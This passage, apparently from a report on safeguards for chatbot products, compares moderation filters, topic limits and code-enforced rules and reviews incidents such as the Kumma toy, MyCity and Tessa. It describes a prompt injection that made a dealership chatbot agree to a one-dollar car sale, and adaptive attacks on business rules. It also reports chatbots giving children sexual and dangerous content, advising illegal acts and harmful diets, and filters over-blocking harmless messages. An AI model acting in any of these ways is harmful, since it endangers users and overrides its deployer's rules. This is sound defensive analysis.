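| Filter on inputs and outputs | Text that resembles the kinds of harm it was built for | Wrong facts in polite language, and breaches of the deployer's own rules |
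| System prompt that limits the subject | Most plainly off-topic requests | Off-topic requests that look relevant, and bad answers on the permitted subject |
| Retrieval from approved documents | Some errors that come from the model's memory | Outdated documents, and passages that the model misreads or that don't fit the patient |
| Allow-list in code | Any action outside the list or over a coded limit | Harmful actions within the list and the limits |
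| Age or account check | Many people who shouldn't have access | Harm to or by people who should have it |

Retrieval can improve answers without making them safe. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports that retrieval raised the average score of a chatbot for Portuguese public services from 3.53 to 4.14 on direct questions. A better average doesn't show how many dangerous errors remain, so the clinic would need to count wrong doses with and without retrieval.

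An account check shows the clinic which patient's account is in use, but not who is typing. An age check on a shared phone has the same limit. A deployer can test either check by asking volunteers who shouldn't have access to try to get in. A developer shouldn't assume a success rate without such a test.

### Filters tested on real failures

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 publicly documented conversations in which a language-model product had misbehaved. They wrote a corrected version of each and ran both sets through ten moderation tools. Seven of the tools flagged at most half of the failures. They also tried three general-purpose models as moderators, giving each a written list of hazards.

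| Tool | Real failures flagged, out of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with the list of hazards | 61 | 5 |

The counts are a better guide than the paper's false-positive percentages, which are false alarms divided by all flagged conversations instead of all safe ones.

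More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which a filter can't detect without a reliable source to check against. Other failures broke a company's own rules, for example by promising a customer something the company didn't offer, or emerged only over several messages. GPT-4o did much better, but its list of hazards came from these same incidents, which probably inflated its score. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using such a small set as a quantitative benchmark. The set is more useful for finding kinds of failure that a filter can't detect, and a developer should assume that filtering doesn't reduce these.

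### When harmful requests are rare

A filter that catches nearly all harmful messages can still be a poor choice if it also blocks many harmless ones. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested filters on 1,100 harmful medical questions and 1,000 harmless clinical ones. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small filter from Meta, caught 98.6% of the harmful questions and blocked 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 46.0% of the harmful questions and blocked 0.2% of the harmless ones.

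Half of the questions in that test were harmful, but very few of a clinic's would be. Suppose a hospital group receives 100,000 patient messages, of which 100 are harmful, and the filters perform as they did in the test:

| Filter | Messages | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 harmful | 99 | 1 |
| Llama Guard | 99,900 harmless | 7,393 | 92,507 |
| OpenAI | 100 harmful | 46 | 54 |
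| OpenAI | 99,900 harmless | 200 | 99,700 |

About one in 76 of the messages that Llama Guard blocks would be harmful, compared with about one in five for OpenAI's tool. Llama Guard would stop 53 more harmful messages than OpenAI's tool, but it would also block 7,193 more harmless ones, or more than 130 for each extra harmful message stopped.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gives a formula for this trade-off. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, and a missed harmful message is λ times as bad as a false alarm, the average cost per message is

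(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate.

Llama Guard is the better choice only if λ is above about 137 when one message in 1,000 is harmful, or above about 1.2 when one in ten is. The hospital group might well accept 137 false alarms to stop one request for help with a poisoning, but not to stop one insult, so it could set a stricter threshold for some categories than for others.

Sending flagged messages to a person instead of blocking them would reduce the harm from false alarms. But reviewing Llama Guard's roughly 7,500 flags at a minute each would take about 125 hours, and a reviewer who finds one real problem in every 76 flags may stop looking carefully. A false alarm can also be dangerous, for example when a filter holds back a message from a patient who has taken a double dose by mistake.

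A filter's catch rate also overstates how much it adds to a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of Li and colleagues' 1,100 harmful questions without a filter, and to 0.1% with Llama Guard. The filter blocked 1,085 of the questions but prevented fewer than 20 unsafe answers. A developer that has already counted the model's refusals can credit the filter only with preventing those few answers.

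Blocking also removed the advice that the model's refusals gave on what to do instead, so the score for safe, helpful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The clinic's message to a blocked patient should therefore explain how to get urgent help.

### Keeping a product to its subject and rules

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used system prompts to turn each of 20 openly available models into 21 single-purpose assistants. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 accepted 99% of relevant English questions and refused 99% of plainly off-topic ones. When the researchers reworded off-topic questions to look relevant, it refused only 29%. A Mistral model refused 76% of the reworded questions, but also 27% of the relevant ones. The off-topic questions were factual exam questions, so these figures measure how well the restriction held, not how much harm it prevented.

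A business may also have rules about how its assistant behaves on the permitted subject. A learning platform, for instance, might forbid its assistant to edit students' essays. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), in *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, wrote 300 such policies for 30 industries and tested six models on 1,100 of the rules, with the policy in the system prompt:

| Type of conversation | Range of clear violations across the six models |
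|---|---|
| One forbidden request | 0.2% to 3.9% |
| Two to four permitted requests, then a forbidden one | 0.1% to 7.9% |
| Conversations that adapt to provoke a violation | 25.1% to 84.4% |

Conversation length alone made little difference, so the high figures in the last row mainly result from determined attacks. They are also higher than the rate for a single conversation, because a rule counted as broken if any of five attempts succeeded. The clinic could use the lower figures as a rough guide to how the chatbot would behave with honest patients, but not with people who try to misuse it. Newer models may do better than the ones in this study, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.

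A general moderation filter does little to enforce business rules. Without the policy in the prompt, the models clearly broke the rules in 9.6% to 19.0% of replies to a single forbidden request, but a standard filter would have flagged at most 0.4% of replies. These filters detect harmful content, and editing an essay isn't harmful in the usual sense, even when a business forbids it.

A classifier built around the product's purpose can do much better. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. It compares each message and reply with a written list of what the agent is for. In tests on four invented assistants, a list of permitted topics caught 93.5% of off-topic messages and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate ones. A list of forbidden topics caught only 14.5% of off-topic messages, because no such list can cover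 everything outside an assistant's purpose.

The researchers used the same list of permitted topics to label the test messages, which probably helped the classifier. Uber reports that in production the classifier wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows under 2% of those it should block. But it judges each message separately and doesn't check the steps an agent takes before replying.

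A strict topic limit could block legitimate questions at the clinic. Uber's classifier blocked 92% of test messages that combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one. A patient who mentions her dizziness and asks about a cold remedy in the same message might get no answer to either. The clinic should forward messages that mix allowed and forbidden topics to a clinician.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

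Some rules are precise enough for a program to enforce. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two models to propose responses to 200 real security incidents at a financial-sector organisation. Two of the five available actions, restoring a computer and cutting it off from the network, required approval. The researchers ran each model with and without the rules in its prompt, then used a program to remove unapproved actions from the plans.

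| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made one model much worse and the other slightly better, so a developer can't assume that adding a rule to a prompt reduces violations. Perhaps naming the restricted actions made Claude more likely to suggest them.

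The program removed all 466 unapproved actions, and no plan lost a step that the human analysts had taken. These results are less impressive than they sound because the program applied the same definition of a violation that the researchers used to count violations, and 431 of the removed actions restored a computer, a step the analysts' records never included. The study also tested only approval rules, since no incident triggered the rules about required steps or their order.

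A list of permitted actions is often too crude to enforce a policy. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on requests designed to make it break a policy in its prompt. The model broke the policy in 13% to 15% of cases and refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Every test violation used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, such as making a transfer above the spending limit, so a list of permitted tools would have blocked none of them. Code that enforces the policy also has to check the amount, the account and the circumstances.

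For the clinic, a program could compare each suggested dose with the maximum for that drug. It would stop a tenfold overdose every time, provided it extracted the drug and dose correctly. It wouldn't stop the model from halving a dose that should stay the same, because the lower dose is also below the maximum. A developer could rely on the check to stop gross overdoses but would still need the clinician to catch ordinary errors.

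The program also needs reliable facts. *NOMOS* (2026) describes checks that use only users' messages and actual results from tools such as databases, never the model's own claims. The clinic's program should likewise take the current dose from the medical record. Missing facts weaken rules in a prompt too. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models that lacked the facts needed to apply the rules. The models broke the rules in 286 of 300 risky cases when the prompt left the rules out, and still did so in 122 when the prompt included them.

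Checks written in code can also be wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four checks to an airline-booking agent in a simulation, and its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. One check was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but another was right only 5% of the time. If a check crashed, the software let the action go ahead. In a clinic, the software should instead hold the dose for a clinician.

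*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them where a hard mechanism is available. But many rules are too vague to enforce in code. No simple program can decide whether a reply is kind or whether a patient's dizziness sounds urgent.

### Why a benchmark result may not carry over

Published results for Meta's Llama Guard show how much a filter's performance can depend on the test:

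| Test material | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (Li and colleagues) | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Six general safety benchmarks (Hu) | 65.5% | Less than 33% |
| Real product failures (Le Jeune and colleagues) | 42.6% | 17.6% |

The tests used different versions of Llama Guard, and Le Jeune and colleagues paired it with a second tool, so the material doesn't explain all of the variation. But a developer that quoted only the top row would give a very misleading picture. Other filters also average well below that row. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three newer or similar filters on 13 datasets. The filters missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones.

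Raising a filter's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the filter miss more harmful content. If a clinic raises the threshold because patients complain about blocked messages, it can no longer cite the catch rate measured at the old setting.

General filters can also miss harm in specialist language, as *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a request to hide one may be a request for help with deception. A filter trained mainly on everyday conversation may not recognise it. The paper's own filter, trained partly on financial, medical and legal material, outperformed WildGuard, a leading general filter, by up to 8.9% on expert-checked prompts from those fields. How reliably a model refuses off-topic questions can also depend on the language used. In Lei and colleagues' tests, Google's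 Gemma-3 27B refused 94% of plainly off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese.

Benchmarks may also be too easy. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) found that a small filter matched a much larger one that reasons before deciding, and suggested that current tests may not be hard enough for reasoning to help. Benchmark questions are also fixed, while a real attacker can change approach after each refusal.

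The deployer therefore needs to test the filter in its own product, with its own language, subject and threshold. A random sample of ordinary messages gives a good estimate of false alarms but a poor one of missed harm. In the hospital group's example, OpenAI's tool lets through nearly 100,000 messages, 54 of them harmful. A random sample of 1,000 of these would have a 58% chance of containing no harmful messages, even though the filter misses more than half of them. The group should instead write harmful test messages, send them through a copy of the system, and report how many the filter catches in each category and language.

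The developer usually can't do this for the deployer, because privacy terms may stop it from reading the messages. Faulkner and colleagues trained a second model on public data to predict when a filter was wrong. For one filter, which was right 58% of the time, the best predictor correctly judged 84% of the filter's decisions. That method still needed the text of the messages. When the researchers replaced the text with coded fingerprints that protect privacy, prediction accuracy for the same filter was only 59%, barely better than assuming the filter was always right.

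## Learning from customer-facing chatbots that lacked safeguards

Tests of reviewers, notices and filters measure how well a safeguard works once someone has put it in place. Public incidents are more useful for learning how safeguards come to be missing. Le Jeune and colleagues needed only the text of 68 failed conversations to test filters, but someone judging a safety argument also has to know what the deployer left out and whether anyone had asked for it. Five questions are worth asking about each incident:

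- What happened? It matters whether a customer came to harm or a tester got a shocking reply.
- Which safeguard was missing or failed? A filter that nobody installed and a filter that let something through call for different corrections to a safety argument.
- Did the developer's terms require it at the time? If they didn't, the deployer broke no rule, and the gap is in the developer's own list.
- Who found out? If outsiders did, the developer can't treat a lack of alerts as evidence that safeguards are in place.
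- What changed afterwards? After a fix, an old incident may be a poor guide to the same product.

### The Kumma teddy bear

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sells a talking teddy bear called Kumma. In 2025 the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model online. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, and reported the results in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. On the default model, Kumma told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they raised sex or drugs early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information and then change the subject. But in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the testers hadn't mentioned.

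The testers were adults, and some pressed the subject. Murray and colleagues think a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions, and they don't describe any child who was harmed.

Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but it was then running a model from the French developer Mistral. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore also attributes the advice on finding knives and pills to Mistral's model, but Murray and colleagues recorded that advice when Kumma was running GPT-4o. Anyone who relied on the news story would blame the wrong developer's model, so it's worth checking the testers' own account.

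Kumma had no age setting, and whatever filtering it had failed in long conversations. Two other toys in the same tests did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, kept refusing to talk about weapons in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, remembered so little from one prompt to the next that its conversations could hardly drift. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its toy may have used a model from the same developer as Kumma's. That suggests the toy makers' designs mattered a good deal, but nobody outside the companies knew exactly which models the other two toys ran on.

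OpenAI's usage policies required companies to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. The toy maker FoloToy broke this rule. Because the rule didn't name a safeguard, OpenAI had nothing to check until a toy failed. OpenAI offered tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toy makers were required to use them or did use them. If a safety argument had assumed that "children's products filter sexual content," its writers could not have cited a clause requiring the filter.

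OpenAI also had reason to ask more of toy makers. In August 2025, three months before the tests were published, it acknowledged that its models' safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Children are likely to have long conversations with a talking toy, so OpenAI could have required toy makers to test hour-long conversations as a condition of use.

The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its rules cover every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them. Monitoring was more likely to catch this problem than the clinic's missing reviewer, because a sexual conversation is visible in the text that passes through the API. But according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings. PIRG,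 a consumer group, exposed the problem using a few toys bought at retail prices.

FoloToy withdrew Kumma and its other AI toys and began an internal audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). The audit took a week. PIRG had published on 13 November, and the bear was on sale again by 28 November, according to an AFP story in Malay Mail (2025).

It is unclear which model the bear used after it returned to sale. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension, but OpenAI didn't confirm this. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reports that FoloToy described its toys on the site as "powered by GPT-4o". MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reports that the site named Coze, a service owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.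 A parent couldn't have told which developer's safety argument, if any, covered the toy.

PIRG tested the bear again in December and found that it no longer explained matches or sexual fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that it tightened its topic limits and now enforces them in a layer that users can't change. If so, the safeguard took only about a week to add, and FoloToy could have had it from the start. But the company may have changed the model at the same time, so the retest can't show how much of the improvement came from the new limits.

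### Two more toys, a year later

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes tests of seven talking toys that PIRG published in November 2026. Two of the toys, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous things. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had.

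The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, had also failed PIRG's tests in 2025. Alilo said then that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review. FoloToy had made a similar promise, and in the 2026 tests its toy Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. Only the retests revealed this difference between the two companies' toys. A developer that reinstates a suspended deployer should therefore ask for test results and repeat some of the tests itself.

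Alilo advertised its bunny in 2025 as using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but Daily Voice doesn't name the model behind the bunny or the panda in the later tests. Without the models' names, we can't tell whose terms applied to either toy in 2026 or whether those terms required better filtering, and we can't attribute the failure to a particular model.

Another toy in the group, Ropet's robotic pet, had a safeguard that didn't work when switched on. The company says "Minor Mode" stops the toy from taking new photographs, but it photographed a researcher with the mode on. If a developer had asked Ropet for evidence of the safeguard, a screenshot of the setting would have seemed sufficient.

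Age labels were just as unreliable. Child-safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, and many of the listings promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an age range that started at 16 or 18. Anyone screening by the listed age range alone would have passed these toys as suitable for older teenagers. One plush bunny, sold for children as young as three, could link to ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't allow anyone under 13 to use.

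Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the AI toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon then removed toys from eight brands and now requires sellers of AI toys to get approval before selling them. California and New York have passed temporary bans, starting in 2027, on selling some of these toys.

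Miko, one of the eight brands, says PIRG's 2026 report named it as having the most consistent guardrails. Amazon seems to have acted against a whole category, so a toy's removal isn't evidence that it lacked a safeguard.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud, in October 2023 to answer small-business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY asked it such questions and found that it advised people to break the law. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*.

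Limiting the chatbot's subjects wouldn't have stopped these answers, because business rules were its subject. A city employee also couldn't review every reply on a service meant to answer immediately. The city needed a set of common questions, with answers checked by its own lawyers, to test the chatbot before launch and after each change. The journalists ran a small version of this test from outside.

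Microsoft's code of conduct for its Azure OpenAI service already told customers to test their applications thoroughly, but the public can't see what the city had agreed to. Hoodline's *Mamdani's Open-Gov Talk Hits a Wall as City Sits on AI Secrets* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the city was still withholding the chatbot's contracts, more than two years after NBC New York requested them. The contracts might show what the vendors had to deliver and how closely anyone monitored the system. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found poor contract oversight across the MyCity programme, which makes careful oversight of the chatbot less likely but doesn't establish what went wrong with it.

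The city's response matters more for a safety argument than the chatbot's errors do. Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses*, that the city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said the city was fixing the problems. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the site now advised visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. This warning made little sense for people who came to find out what the law required of them. THE CITY (2024) found that the chatbot kept encouraging illegal behaviour after the story came out.

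New York City's chatbot was still running after the mayor left office. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported on 30 January that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to end it, citing its cost of around half a million dollars, but that nobody had yet set a date for taking it down. VICE describes it as discontinued. The city, as the deployer, knew for almost two years that the chatbot gave harmful advice, and kept it running until a new mayor needed to save money. A developer can't assume that deployers will fix or withdraw a product they learn is unsafe.

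### Tessa and the vendor in the middle

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Psychologists had written its replies in advance, and the company Cass ran the software. In a randomised trial of about 700 women, the scripted version had reduced worry about weight and shape.

In May 2023, as the charity prepared to close its human-staffed helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and posted its replies online. Tessa had recommended that she count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. That advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down within days.

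NPR reported the following month that Cass had added a question-and-answer feature using generative AI in an upgrade the year before. The charity said that nobody had consulted it about the change, which it wouldn't have approved. Cass's chief executive said the change was within their contract. The name of the underlying model never became public, so we can't check what its developer required.

The missing safeguard was a rule that the charity had to approve and retest any new version of the chatbot before people used it. The trial evidence was sound, but it came from an earlier version that was no longer in use. The charity could have shown an assessor the genuine trial results, scripts and names of the psychologists, and the assessor would still have approved a version that the trial had not tested.

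The fifty clinics that buy their blood-pressure chatbot from one software company could easily end up in the charity's position. If the company adds a feature that answers diet questions without sending them to the review queue, each clinic's records will still show that a clinician approved every message in the queue.

### Chatbots that made promises

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, discovered that its sales chatbot would write computer code. One visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer legally binding. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. He didn't get the car, and the dealership took the chatbot down.

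The firm Fullpath supplied the chatbot, which used OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI's usage policies at the time required chatbots to disclose that they were AI, and had extra rules for medical, legal and financial products. They didn't require a dealership to limit its chatbot to talking about cars, or to stop it from agreeing to prices. The dealership was careless with its own business, but it doesn't appear to have skipped anything OpenAI had asked for.

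Fullpath's chief executive said that ordinary shoppers ask about things like service appointments, and that these visitors had come for silly tricks. He had a point, because we can learn something from the incident about people who set out to break a chatbot, but not much about honest customers.

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with this policy.

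Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this argument. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

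The evidence doesn't show that a language model invented the policy in this case, though people often cite it as an example of that. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The chatbot may well have been returning a reply that an employee wrote or forgot to update. There may have been no model developer, and therefore no usage policy to break. Whatever technology the chatbot used, the airline could have prevented the error by checking the chatbot's answers against its fare rules.

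### How the safeguards went missing

| Case | Safeguard missing or failed | Did the developer's terms require it? | Who exposed it | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, 2025 | Filtering that holds up in long conversations; an age setting | They required the result but not clearly either safeguard | A consumer group | GPT-4o by default |
| Alilo and GoLabs toys, 2026 | Filtering that holds up in long conversations | Unknown | A consumer group | Unknown |
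| Ropet's robotic pet, 2026 | A block on photographs, switched on but not working | Unknown | A consumer group | Unknown |
| MyCity, 2024 | Answers tested against city law; a rule for taking the chatbot offline | Microsoft's general code called for testing; the city's contract is secret | Journalists | A model on Microsoft's cloud |
| Tessa, 2023 | Approval and retesting of a vendor's changes | Unknown | A user | Scripted at first; the later model is unknown |
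| Chevrolet dealership, 2023 | Limits on subject and on price promises | No | Website visitors | ChatGPT |
| Air Canada, 2022 | Answers compared with the airline's own policy | Unknown, and there may have been no developer | A customer | Unknown; perhaps not a language model |

In the table, only Kumma's maker clearly broke a developer's rule. A developer that recorded only breaches of its terms would therefore miss most of these cases, even though every product lacked something it needed. Some of the missing safeguards belong on the developer's list of requirements, but the deployer is responsible for identifying others, such as the one Air Canada's chatbot lacked.

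Outsiders exposed every failure in the table, partly because a company whose own staff catch a problem usually fixes it without publicizing it. The table shows that developers and deployers can miss failures an outsider finds within a few hours, but not that they never find such failures themselves.

### Better models and unchanged designs

Some of these failures are less likely with current models. A visitor would probably have to work much harder today to get a sales chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar. Newer models are probably also less likely to go along when a child's conversation with a toy turns explicit, and FoloToy's improvement may be partly due to a newer model.

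A better model only helps if the deployer chooses it, though. Kumma's owners could pick from a menu of models, and a company that sells a cheap toy has an incentive to keep using a cheap or old model. The panda and the bunny failed in late 2026, when far better models had been available for a year. A developer can't apply its newest model's test results to products that still run on an older model.

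Local rules are still difficult even for strong models, as the chatbots' mistakes about voting logistics before the 2026 midterms showed. Questions about New York's rules on tips and tenants are similar. A new MyCity chatbot would probably make fewer mistakes than the old one, but the city would still need to check the chatbot's answers against its lawyers' answers to find them.

A better model doesn't fix faults elsewhere in the product. A more capable model would have repeated Air Canada's outdated text if the airline had supplied it. It wouldn't have ensured that the eating-disorder charity knew about Cass's upgrade, or fixed the pet's camera. It might even have made Tessa's problem harder to notice, because if the new feature had given good answers for months, nobody would have had a reason to ask when it was added.

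### Why incidents can't give a rate

These cases became public because someone could reach the chatbot, get a striking reply and post it. Suppose a developer relies on 1,000 deployers to add a certain safeguard. There will be three news stories if 300 deployers skip it and 1% of those end up in the news, or if 30 skip it and 10% of those do. We therefore can't tell from the number of stories how many deployers skipped the safeguard.

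PIRG's tests are better evidence than news stories because they include toys that passed. But PIRG chose seven toys from a market with dozens on Amazon alone, and didn't claim to have chosen them at random. Even if the sample had been random, two failures in seven would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

Some missing safeguards will hardly ever make the news. If a clinic stops reviewing AI-drafted messages, a patient sees the same polite message as before, and if the dose is wrong she may blame the drug. The lack of news reports about unreviewed dose suggestions is therefore very weak evidence that clinics review them.

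A single case can still refute a claim about what deployers always do. A developer can't claim that deployers always know which version of a product they are offering, because Tessa's deployer didn't, or that they always withdraw a product once they learn it gives harmful advice, because MyCity's deployer didn't.

### Turning incidents into tests

Each incident also suggests a check that a developer can add to its conditions of use. For the clinic's chatbot, these might be:

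- After Kumma, testers hold hour-long conversations with the chatbot as well as short ones. They repeat each several times, since PIRG's toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question.
- After Ropet's pet, testers try to get a message past each safeguard while it is switched on, instead of checking the settings page.
- After Tessa, the software company gives the clinic written notice before it changes the model or adds a feature, and patients don't get the new version until it has passed the seeded-error test.
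- After Air Canada, someone compares the chatbot's answers with the clinic's own leaflets whenever either changes.
- After MyCity, the clinic decides in advance how many harmful replies would take the chatbot offline, and names a person on each shift who can switch it off without asking a manager.

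## Approving use cases and limiting access

Until 2022, OpenAI reviewed its customers' applications. A company had to describe what it was building, list its safeguards and wait for an answer. OpenAI had ended these reviews by the time FoloToy put GPT-4o into a teddy bear, so FoloToy did not have to show OpenAI the product first.

A developer that approves deployers can ask whether they have a safeguard before anyone relies on it, and can reject those that don't. How much this supports the safety argument depends on what the developer checked and how long what it found stays true.

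### What each step can verify

Suppose a developer made clinics apply before they could use its model to suggest doses:

| Step | What the developer can verify | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Someone with an email address at the clinic applied | The applicant has authority to speak for the clinic |
| Identity check | The business registration and the applicant's identity document | The clinic won't let anyone else use the account |
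| Declared use | A demonstration of the chatbot, and its system prompt | The clinic will use the model only in this way |
| Required safeguards | The review queue's software, and results of a trial run | Clinicians will still review drafts next month |
| Decision | The evidence meets written criteria | The evidence is genuine and typical |
| Conditions | Limits in the developer's own software, such as an expiry date | Duties outside that software, such as staffing |
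| Renewal | New test results, and changes since the last approval | What happened in between |

A developer can sometimes enforce a condition in its own software instead of trusting a promise, though no such control exists for the clinic's review. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme that lets vetted security professionals do work that Anthropic's models normally block. For the higher levels of access, an organisation only has to attest that it does background checks on staff, but its workspace stays disabled until its API key settings meet Anthropic's rules.

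For everything else, evidence is useful only if a deployer without the safeguard would struggle to produce it. Suppose 1,000 clinics apply and 700 of them will staff the review queue. If the developer asks only for a written description of the review, perhaps 95% of the 700 pass, but so do 90% of the other 300, since anyone can describe a review. The developer approves 935 clinics, and 71% of them staff the queue, which is hardly better than the 70% it would get by approving everyone.

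Suppose it requires a staff roster and a month of seeded-error results from a trial run, and approves only 20% of the 300. It approves 725 clinics in total, and 92% of them staff the queue. The requirement might also lead some clinics to set up a review they would otherwise have skipped.

### OpenAI's app review

OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of customers in June 2020. In September that year, it described a "mandatory production review process" that every application had to pass before going live. Reviewers considered how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the company building it planned to deal with misuse. They worried most about products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. They considered a product safer if the company kept a human in the loop, filtered content, or limited subjects, users or the length of outputs.

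On the Pre-Launch Review Request form, OpenAI asked applicants for a video of the product, up to two minutes per feature, that included at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Applicants also described their users and their safeguards, such as filters, human review and telling people that content was AI-generated. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

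A two-minute video can show that a filter exists, but it couldn't have shown how Kumma behaved after an hour. Similarly, a video of a clinician approving a draft couldn't show how many wrong doses she would catch.

The changelog of OpenAI's usage policies shows how its review of applications changed. In March 2021 the company added detailed case-by-case requirements. Around then, nine months after the API's launch, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3, few enough for a small team to examine individually. It dropped the waiting list for developers that November but still reviewed applications before they went live (OpenAI, 2021). By June 2022 it had sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements.

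From 25 October 2022, deployers no longer had to wait for OpenAI's approval. They could launch as soon as they submitted a new registration form confirming that they complied with OpenAI's policies and were sending an identifier for each end user. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration and said it would look for violations with both automated and manual methods.

In March 2023, TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* reported the end of pre-launch review as a new change. But OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published the same day, listed it among changes made over the previous six months, which fits the dates in the changelog.

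### Why the review ended

A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the past year. The company had replaced a queue of forms with a system that investigates suspicious traffic after launch. TechCrunch pointed out that the change also reduced review staff's workload and let OpenAI take on more customers while it was under pressure to make a profit. OpenAI believed the change would prevent misuse more effectively with less friction for developers, according to a post quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on the company's forum.

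The high approval rate may mean that nearly all the applicants had good safeguards, or that reviewers couldn't tell from a form which ones did, so it doesn't show that the review was unnecessary. In the clinic example, the developer that learned almost nothing still approved 93.5% of applicants. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many applications it received or refused, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

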